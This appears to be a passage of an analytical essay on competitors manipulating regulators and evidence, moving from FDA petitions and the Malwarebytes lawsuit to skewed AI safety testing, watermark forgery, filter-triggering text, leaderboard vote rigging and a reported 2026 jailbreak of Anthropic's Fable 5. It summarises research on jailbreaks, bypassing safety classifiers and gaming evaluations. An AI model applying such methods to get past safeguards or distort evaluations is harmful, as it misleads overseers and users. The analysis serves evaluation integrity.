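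A petition that is bound to fail can still be worth filing. Suppose a drug's maker would earn $800,000 a day less once generics went on sale. A petition that costs $500,000 would pay for itself by delaying the generic for a single day. Even a 2% chance of a 60-day delay would make it worth filing, because the expected gain is $960,000. This is an extreme case of raising a rival's costs, since the generic earns nothing while it is kept off the market.

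The 2007 law does not fully remove this incentive. FDA scientists still have to read a petition that may run to hundreds of pages and write an answer that will survive a lawsuit, and they may want to finish it before the generic goes on sale. Carrier and Minniti found that the agency often approved a generic at about the same time as it answered the petition against it. The petition may have delayed the approval, or the FDA may have had to settle the same scientific questions for both and finished them together. The FDA's reports to Congress list only a few approvals that it formally delayed because of petitions, although they would not include every day its staff lost to petitions.

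In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, accused the drug company ViroPharma of sending the FDA 43 filings and bringing three lawsuits to keep generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin off the market. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's petition in April 2012 and approved generics the same day. The commission said the delay cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the law the commission sued under required a current or imminent violation, and ViroPharma's conduct had ended about five years before the suit. The court did not decide whether the petitions were a sham.

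### When a security program calls a competitor's product a threat

Noerr-Pennington protects petitions to the government, so it does not protect a company that warns its own customers about a competitor. Malwarebytes and Enigma Software both sell programs that find and remove unwanted software. Enigma alleges that in late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag Enigma's products as "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Malwarebytes' program also blocked them. Enigma sued, claiming that Malwarebytes had done this to divert Enigma's customers, according to Justia's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019).

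Enigma relied mainly on the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets a company sue a competitor over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. The statement can be about either company's products, but it must deceive customers in a way that matters to their choice and must have harmed the company that sues. That company does not have to prove that the competitor knew the statement was false, so the Act is much harsher on honest mistakes than the law on copyright notices is.

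Malwarebytes first argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act made it immune. The section protects companies that give people the technical means to block material that the company or its users consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", as *Ninth Circuit Reaffirms Limit on Section 230 Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content* explains. In September 2019 a federal appeals court held that this protection did not cover blocking software that a company finds objectionable for anticompetitive reasons. Its revised opinion of 31 December kept the result but removed some broader language, according to *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2020). Tushnet agreed with the dissenting judge that the law itself contains no exception for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in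 2020.

The 2019 ruling worried people who had no stake in Malwarebytes. Goldman (2019) argued in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that it would paralyse security companies' decisions and expose them to more lawsuits. Fake antivirus programs are a common kind of malicious software, and their makers could now call themselves competitors and sue anyone who blocked them. But full immunity would have let a security company block every honest competitor without ever having to justify it. The ruling required Malwarebytes to defend its labels in court but did not hold it liable. Such a defence is a serious expense for a small firm, even when its labels are right.

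The parties next disputed whether the labels were facts or opinions. In 2021 the trial court dismissed the case because it considered all the labels opinions. Malwarebytes welcomed the decision and quoted the court's reasoning that users knew the company's criteria and could choose to release a program from quarantine.

In June 2023 the appeals court voted two to one to partly reverse the dismissal. The Ninth Circuit decided that when a computer security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat", the claim is closer to a statement of objective fact than to an opinion. An expert can examine a program and find out whether it harms a computer. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Cybersecurity Company's Claims Against Competitor*, the majority also rejected Malwarebytes' free-speech defence, writing that a company could not excuse misleading claims about a competitor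 by trying to "wrap them in a First Amendment flag".

*The fact/opinion divide* (Tushnet, 2023) reports that the reversal did not extend to the label "potentially unwanted program". That label is hard to prove false because whether a user would want a program is a matter of taste. This gives a dishonest competitor a reason to use vague words. A security program can quarantine a product as "potentially unwanted" just as effectively as it can quarantine a "threat", and many users will not notice the difference.

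Goldman objected in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that threats lie on a spectrum. A program that steals passwords is a threat by any definition, but specialists may disagree about one that exaggerates minor problems to sell an upgrade. The curl bug whose severity score fell from 9.8 to 3.3 shows how widely such judgements can differ. Still, some labels are plainly wrong, and a rule that treated every "threat" label as opinion would protect those too.

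Malwarebytes tried again to have the case dismissed and failed. One issue was whether a warning inside a program counts as advertising. Malwarebytes offered a free trial, and a user who saw many threats had more reason to pay for the full version. Goldman explained in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that if some of those threats were competitors' products, the user also had less reason to buy one of them. He thought the court was stretching the law to call this advertising.

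Malwarebytes also argued that it had published its definitions of "threat" and "malicious", so a reasonable customer would not think it was calling Enigma's products malware. The court disagreed, noting Enigma's claim that hundreds of users had complained to it after seeing the labels (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*). Published criteria help an expert check a warning, but few people read them when a security program warns that their computer is at risk.

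On 6 June 2024, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024) to continue, having earlier dismissed the case. At that stage a judge must assume that the accusations in a complaint are true, so his order did not decide whether Enigma's products were dangerous or why Malwarebytes had flagged them. More than seven years after Malwarebytes first flagged the products, no court had ruled on either question.

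## How test evidence against an AI model can be skewed or planted

A competitor's warning about an AI model is harder to check than one about a security program, which an expert can take apart. The model may answer the same question safely 99 times and dangerously once. Testers also have to choose how often to ask, which version to use and what counts as a dangerous answer. A company can make these choices in ways that mislead the market about a competitor's model without reporting any false numbers. It could also plant evidence, which researchers have done in several ways, mostly in the laboratory.

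### How many times the tester asks

If a model has a chance *p* of giving a dangerous answer each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose *p* is 1% for B's model and 2% for A's, so that A's is the worse of the two. A puts each question to B's model 100 times and to its own model once, and counts a question as failed if it draws even one dangerous answer. B's model then fails about 63% of the questions and A's fails 2%. With equal numbers of attempts, A's model would always look worse:

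| Attempts per question | B's model (*p* = 1%) | A's model (*p* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

Asking 100 times is not dishonest, because a person who wants a dangerous answer can keep trying, and 63% is a fair estimate of how often that would work on B's model. But a patient who asks once faces a 1% risk, so the marketplace needs to know whether A's figure describes repeated attempts or a single question.

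In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old Meta model. When the model answered each request once, none of their three judging methods found a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request, the strictest method, an LLM judge, found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A rough check by hand put the figure at 42%.

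Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted published comparisons too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The older attack got one answer to each request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking answer for the judge. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers also sent plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers unusually random, and succeeded with 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of a sophisticated jailbreak's success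 may come from the number of tries.

Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking of attacks. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a jailbreak that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that wraps it in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request, and the story attack only one. When both could draw up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The researchers also changed how the rewriting attack searched for a good wording, so the number of attempts explains only part of the reversal.

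The marketplace can't use the formula to work out *p* from A's 63%, because the formula only works if every question is equally risky. If half of the questions had a 2% chance of a dangerous answer and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but only 43% of the questions would get a dangerous answer at least once in 100 attempts. To work out the risk of a dangerous answer when a question is asked once, the marketplace needs A's record of every attempt.

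A can also skew the result by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose it questions B's model until the first dangerous answer, then reports one failure in that number of attempts. If the true failure rate is 1%, the rates reported this way will average 4.7%, because runs that fail early produce very high rates. B can likewise make its model look safe by stopping while it has seen no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure. Neither method works if the tester has to fix the number of attempts in advance.

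### Which model, and which questions

"B's model" can refer to different versions or setups. A may have tested a version that B replaced a month ago. It may have left out B's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which might tell it to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. Or it may have tested the model alone, although customers buy a product with filters that check each answer before anyone sees it. Maple and colleagues, who produced the MLCommons benchmark, expect systems with such safeguards to resist jailbreaks better than a model alone.

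A test of the bare model can still be the right one. If B lets other companies download its model and run it without the filters, those companies' customers will get the bare model's answers. But a hospital that buys the complete product needs a test of it with its filters on.

Even a tester that tries to be fair can't always use the same settings for every model. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason before it answers. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 without a system prompt, and xAI's Grok 4 with a system prompt and with thinking on. Anthropic published these differences and warned that they might affect the results. A marketplace can't allow for such differences if A leaves them out of its report.

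The choice of questions matters at least as much. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 prompts and kept only those that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models. Among these they favoured prompts that most of the models had answered safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 hazards. This suits a study of jailbreaks, which needs dangerous questions that models usually refuse, but it means that the 11.08% rate of unsafe answers to the plain prompts is not the rate that ordinary users would see.

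An accuser could report only the worst category. The same eight models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of the plain prompts about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content, so reporting only sexual content would give a rate 13 times as high as reporting only violent crime. The benchmark could not support A's claim about painkillers because it leaves out medical advice. It does so because its safety standard requires only a disclaimer for such advice, and someone who uses a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers.

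Some prompts in "harmful" test sets are harmless, and a model that answers them helpfully gets a bad safety score. Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also examined ten prompts about politics that another study had written to break AI companies' rules. Complying with them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

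A jailbreak's success rate also depends on its settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 versions of a jailbreak that hides requests in a code. Against the model Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded with 81 of 100 requests, the worst succeeded with none, and the average was about 16%. Every request succeeded with at least one version. An accuser could therefore truthfully report 0%, 16%, 81% or 100% for the same jailbreak and model. The 100% figure is the most relevant for B's engineers, because an attacker can also try all 36 versions, but it would be misleading to compare it with the result for a model tested against only one version.

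Tuning a jailbreak on one model can also make that model look worse than others. MLCommons chose its attack settings partly by trying them on a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and later realised that this model was one of the eight in the benchmark. It had also used the model to write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues disclosed the overlap and calculated that leaving out that attack would not change the model's grade. A dishonest competitor could do this on purpose by tuning attacks against B's model for weeks and then using them unchanged on its own model.

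Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must measure the same thing, so a rate for one attempt cannot be compared with a rate for 392 attempts. Second, each rate must be accurate. Even if A tests both models in the same way, its comparison will fail the second condition if its judge makes too many mistakes.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's misses and false positives both affect the rate that it reports:

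apparent rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose company B's model gives dangerous answers 1% of the time, and company A grades the model's answers with a judge that has the same error rates as the MLCommons judge, which misses 16.4% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. A would then measure a dangerous-answer rate of about 38% (0.01 × 0.836 + 0.99 × 0.379).

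Those error rates are also far from fitting the benchmark itself. The judge flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreak prompts, and for that figure the formula gives a true rate of minus 42%, which is impossible.

The judge's false-positive rate in the benchmark must therefore have been 18.65% or less, unless the judge missed more than four-fifths of the unsafe answers. If it still missed 16.4% of them, the true share of unsafe answers could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. Nobody can use the published error rates to correct the 18.65% figure.

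Maple and colleagues measured the error rates on a set of labelled answers that differed from the benchmark answers in several ways. The 859 labelled answers came from 12 models and only 15 original prompts, while the benchmark used eight models and 264 prompts. Two of the benchmark's attacks did not appear in the labelled set, and the benchmark may also have contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The labels are also less certain than they look, because nine reviewers checked the first 40 answers but only one person labelled each of the other 819.

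Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise. They grade each model against a reference model evaluated by the same judge, and for now MLCommons withholds each model's results for individual hazards. Grading by comparison removes much of the error that affects all models equally, but it doesn't help if the judge makes more mistakes about one model than another.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how large that problem can be. Two models each give unsafe answers half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge could still label 46% of the first model's answers unsafe and 60% of the second's. This would happen if it flagged 76% of the first model's unsafe answers and 16% of its safe ones, but 90% and 30% for the second. If the second model were B's, A could present a 14-point gap that came entirely from the judge's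 errors.

The developers of one attack noticed that two judges scoring the answers often mistook the distinctive safe answers of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A model that explains why a request is dangerous could easily score worse than one that only says "I can't help with that."

The way answers are judged can affect a test's result more than the model does. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a familiar refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when an LLM judge also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 answers from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A company could truthfully report that a competitor's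 model "failed to refuse" 96% of harmful requests, and few readers would guess that most of the answers were useless to a criminal.

Some automated judges rate the question instead of the answer. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard marked 45% of empty answers unsafe, apparently because the requests were harmful. An accuser who used it without checking its ratings could report a model as dangerous when the model had given no answer.

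Judges may also be worst at assessing the kind of claim A is making. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A wrong painkiller dose is probably closer to bad financial advice, because it looks like an ordinary, helpful answer until someone checks the amount.

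### Judges that favour their own developer's models

A will probably be tempted to use its own model as the judge, because it is cheap and A's engineers know it well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it a conflict of interest when a model judges its own safety or that of a closely related model. Researchers have repeatedly measured models' favouritism towards themselves and related models, although mostly in judgements of quality rather than safety.

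When an AI model judges answers, a high score for its own doesn't prove bias, because its answers may be better. For *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), people and nine AI models rated 5,364 answers written by those models. The researchers checked whether each model scored its own answers higher than other answers that people had rated equally good. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and they also favoured their developers' other models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Meta's Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower.

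A poor method can make good models look biased. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of freely downloadable models. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, and the difference almost exactly tracked how good the families were. They then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and found that each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

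To the judges, text from their own family was about twice as predictable, piece by piece, as text from the others. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the estimated bias by 61%. This suggests a judge could favour models from its own family simply because they write in a similar way, without anyone at A intending it, though it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

Hiding the models' names may not stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers with the names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly. In longer conversations with simulated patients, the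 average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Strict yes-or-no criteria do not always stop models from favoring their own output either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked AI judges whether code would pass particular tests, which they could verify by running the code. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it passed if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right 97% of the time, so the ratio reflects few errors. When the judges checked whether answers had followed simple instructions, most showed too little bias to distinguish from chance.

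Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a large collection of medical conversations. HealthBench has no answer key, so they measured the bias against a majority vote of five judges from different developers. GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points on this measure, but several other judges underrated themselves.

Other results are also mixed. *UDA* (2025) found that judges' bias toward their own answers ranged from −38% to +90%. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but mostly because those answers are better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as judges using fixed grading criteria and found no self-preference. Both scored the Anthropic model's answers slightly higher. The experiment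 tested only one model from each company, so it can't rule out self-preference in other models.

These studies give the marketplace good reason to distrust a comparison in which A's judge scores both A's and B's models. They are weaker evidence against a report that covers only B's answers. In the code experiment, judges graded their own mistakes too leniently, which would make A's model look safer than it is. The experiment did not show judges reporting nonexistent faults in a competitor's work, and none of these experiments measured how often a judge wrongly calls a competitor's answer unsafe.

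### What a second judge changes

A company can answer the suspicion of bias by having another company's model repeat the judging. Anthropic did this in its study of political bias, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge and GPT-5 checked a sample. The two agreed on 92% of individual verdicts about whether a model had treated both sides equally. Their overall scores for the models were also strongly correlated, at 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

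The judges still disagreed, most of all about Meta's Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them avoided the request or argued its side less persuasively, while Claude marked these pairs down. Neither judge was clearly wrong, because they gave different weight to parts of the same instructions. If Meta had disputed its score, this disagreement would have been the place to start.

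Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share the same mistakes. Anthropic found that human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Two models that agree more often than people do may both be right, or they may have learned the same biases from similar training data.

A second judge can also overturn a finding. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. With the first judge, three of four models showed a statistically significant difference. With Llama Guard as the judge, only one did, even after the researchers corrected its verdicts on empty answers. The first judge checked for answers that gave harmful help, while Llama Guard also flagged refusals that discussed the danger in detail. An accuser who tried both judges could report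 only the first judge's results and publish three findings instead of one.

Larger panels reduce the effect of a judge's favouritism. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Among the judges that Awuni and colleagues studied, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented each family equally.

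A panel can also be unfair to companies that have no judge on it. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an audit of how models behave in staged situations, judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every conversation. If each judge favoured its own developer's models by six points, averaging the three scores would cut that advantage to two points, but xAI's Grok 4, which was also audited, would get none.

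A safer approach is to use a judge from a company whose models are not in the test, then compare its verdicts with people's. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude as the judge and tested no Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-4o rechecked 250 answers, and a person labelled 185 without seeing Claude's verdicts. Agreement between the person and Claude on whether an answer was unsafe scored 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If A's own judge called 43 answers dangerous, a pharmacist could read them all in an afternoon.

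### Harmful text with a forged watermark

Skewed tests use real answers from B's model, but a forger could write harmful text and make it look as if B's model had produced it. Some developers mark their models' text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but a detector can recognise. If the marketplace treated a detector's result as proof, anyone who could imitate B's watermark could frame B.

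In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) learned enough from a watermarked model's output to imitate its watermark, and could also remove watermarks from AI-generated text. For less than $50, these attacks on leading watermarking schemes succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The researchers tested the attacks in a laboratory and did not report any company using them against a competitor.

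The obvious defences have drawbacks. Pang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that a watermark designed to survive editing also survives when someone edits a harmless text into a harmful one. A digital signature on the exact text would expose the change, because altering a single word invalidates the signature, but a student could then hide that an AI had written an essay by altering one word.

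B's own records are a useful check if B keeps them and the marketplace trusts them. They don't help if A could have run a downloadable copy of B's model on its own computers. Even a real watermark shows only which model wrote the text, and A might have used a jailbreak and 100 attempts to get it.

### Harmless content that sets off a filter

Another kind of planted evidence exploits false positives. An attacker creates harmless content that an automatic filter flags as dangerous. If a marketplace's filter finds such content in B's product, the marketplace may suspend B. If the filter is part of B's own product, it may start blocking requests from B's customers, who will conclude that the product is broken.

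Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) created innocent-looking pieces of text, only about 30 characters long, that made the safety filter Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of users' requests. An attacker would first have to insert the text into those requests without the users noticing, which is a serious obstacle outside a laboratory. The experiment measured how easily someone could fool the filter, but it did not measure how often anyone has tried this on a competitor.

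The closest thing to a real case is the unproven allegation against Kaspersky. Antivirus companies were vulnerable partly because they copied one another's verdicts. A marketplace that copies another company's list of unsafe AI products without checking it would be vulnerable in the same way.

A second filter of a different design helps, because text that causes a false alarm in one may not do so in the other. A person who reads the flagged content can often see that it is harmless, and should try removing any odd passage to see whether the alarm stops. But filters process far more content than people can read, so a marketplace might reserve human review for cases where a flag would get a product removed.

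### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards let users compare two models' answers without seeing the models' names and vote for the better one. They mostly measure what users like, so a low rank is not evidence that a model is unsafe. A competitor could still cite a low rank as evidence that users don't trust B's model. A leaderboard where people voted on safety would have the same weaknesses.

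Even on a leaderboard that hides the models' names from voters, A could vote against B's model every time it appears if A can recognize its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In a simulation of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard of this type, about a thousand dishonest votes were enough to move a model up or down the ranking.

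Min and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to hundreds in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. A leaderboard calculates each model's rating from all results together, so a vote between two other models can also shift B's position. They tested this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes and did not alter the public ranking.

Close contests are the easiest to rig. If company B's model had won 520 of 1,000 honest comparisons with company A's, 100 fake votes against it would cut its share from 52% to 47% and put A's model ahead. If B's model had won 800, the same 100 votes would still leave it ahead with 73%.

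Huang and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences. The site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for automated or suspicious voters, and it planned to add logins and more bot checks. These measures make an attack more expensive because each fake voter needs a convincing account. Like Expedia's booking rule, they can also discourage honest people from taking part.

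In the best-documented case of a company gaming Chatbot Arena, the company was promoting its own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard allowed developers to test several versions and publish only the best result. Its operators disputed parts of the paper's criticism. Selective publication can skew results even without false votes. If 27 equally good models receive slightly different scores by chance, the highest score will overstate how good they are, just as the worst result from 27 tests of B's model would overstate how dangerous it is.

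## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 a test report by Amazon's researchers led the US government to restrict an AI model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) called this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading model. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access to its models, but it also made competing models. No public evidence found so far shows that Amazon's report was false or that Amazon meant to harm a competitor. The case still matters because the officials who acted on the report would probably have treated a dishonest one the same way.

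### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small group of partners who used it to defend their systems. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattack. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

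Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year. Anthropic then gave Mythos access to about 50 organisations that were not on the list officials had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off one such company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government might therefore have imposed some restriction even without a report from Amazon.

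Amazon's researchers found they could get past Fable's safeguards by rewording a request the model had refused. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan.

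Another unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). It is unclear whether the researchers ran their tests because of that request. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called officials that evening or the next morning.

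According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running. A Commerce Department order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred the company from giving any foreign national access without government approval, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

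### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The government "reluctantly" imposed the controls only after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks also thought it inconsistent of Anthropic to play down the bypass after lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

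A senior White House official told Politico that the order came after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had simply declared a 90-minute deadline. The blogger thezvi quotes both in *The Once And Future Fable #2*.

The known times fit parts of each account. Amodei was on the phone with senior officials by about 1:15 p.m., according to the person close to Anthropic, and the order came four hours later. The two sides therefore had hours to talk, and the government waited almost three hours past its own deadline to act. During the calls, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model, while Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

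It is fair to say that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model, but the claim that it "refused to fix the flaw" is harder to support. Anthropic announced a fix 18 days later, after working on it with the government. It could hardly have developed the fix in an afternoon, so withdrawal was probably the only demand it could have met by the deadline.

Some people who thought the order was a mistake also criticised Anthropic. thezvi argued that it should have tried to persuade the officials and, if that failed, taken the model down while both sides worked out the facts. A Semafor columnist thought Anthropic had praised its safeguards so highly that the inevitable jailbreak surprised the government. Anthropic says it warned at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks.

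### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic accepts the core of Amazon's finding. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The company's statement on the night of the order had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws.

The two sides disagreed about how much danger this added. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. A test that every model on the market passes can't show that one of them is more dangerous than the others. But Anthropic, the accused company, ran these tests itself, so officials had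 good reason to want someone else to repeat them.

The officials were also worried about more than what Amazon's researchers had obtained. One told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. On this view, a minor success against Fable was alarming because the same safeguards blocked access to much more dangerous abilities. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

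That argument depends on how much the bypass unlocked. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and that Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked as a precaution. No public evidence shows that the method gave access to Mythos's most dangerous abilities.

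The government may have had information it did not disclose. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not learn what evidence they had. In Tom's Hardware's account, the group had gained access to Mythos, which would be a different problem from a flaw in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the bypass.

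Only one outside expert is known to have read Amazon's report at the time. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, received it privately from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that their successful requests were the kind that people who defend software make every day. She thought the model had done what it should. This is a strong point, but it doesn't make the finding harmless, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can exploit that flaw on any computer that doesn't yet have the repair.

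Moussouris had ties to both sides. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that officials described her as a "radical Democrat". Neither her politics nor Amazon's investments bear on the factual questions of whether she read the report correctly and whether Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards.

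Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that Amazon's findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Moussouris noted that her fellow signatories had not yet read the report. They were well qualified to say what AI models in general can do and what defenders would lose without them, but their signatures add little to one review by somebody who had seen the evidence.

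### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reported. Documents for Anthropic's stock market listing later showed that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Investors had most recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If Amazon held the full 12%, a 10% fall in that valuation would reduce the value of its stake by about $11.6 billion. Amazon would also lose sales because its cloud customers could no longer use Fable.

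Amazon would have had to win a great deal of business for its own models to make up for such a loss, so a false report may well have cost it more than it gained. This makes sabotage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since nobody outside the company knows how its executives weighed these interests or whether they expected such a drastic response.

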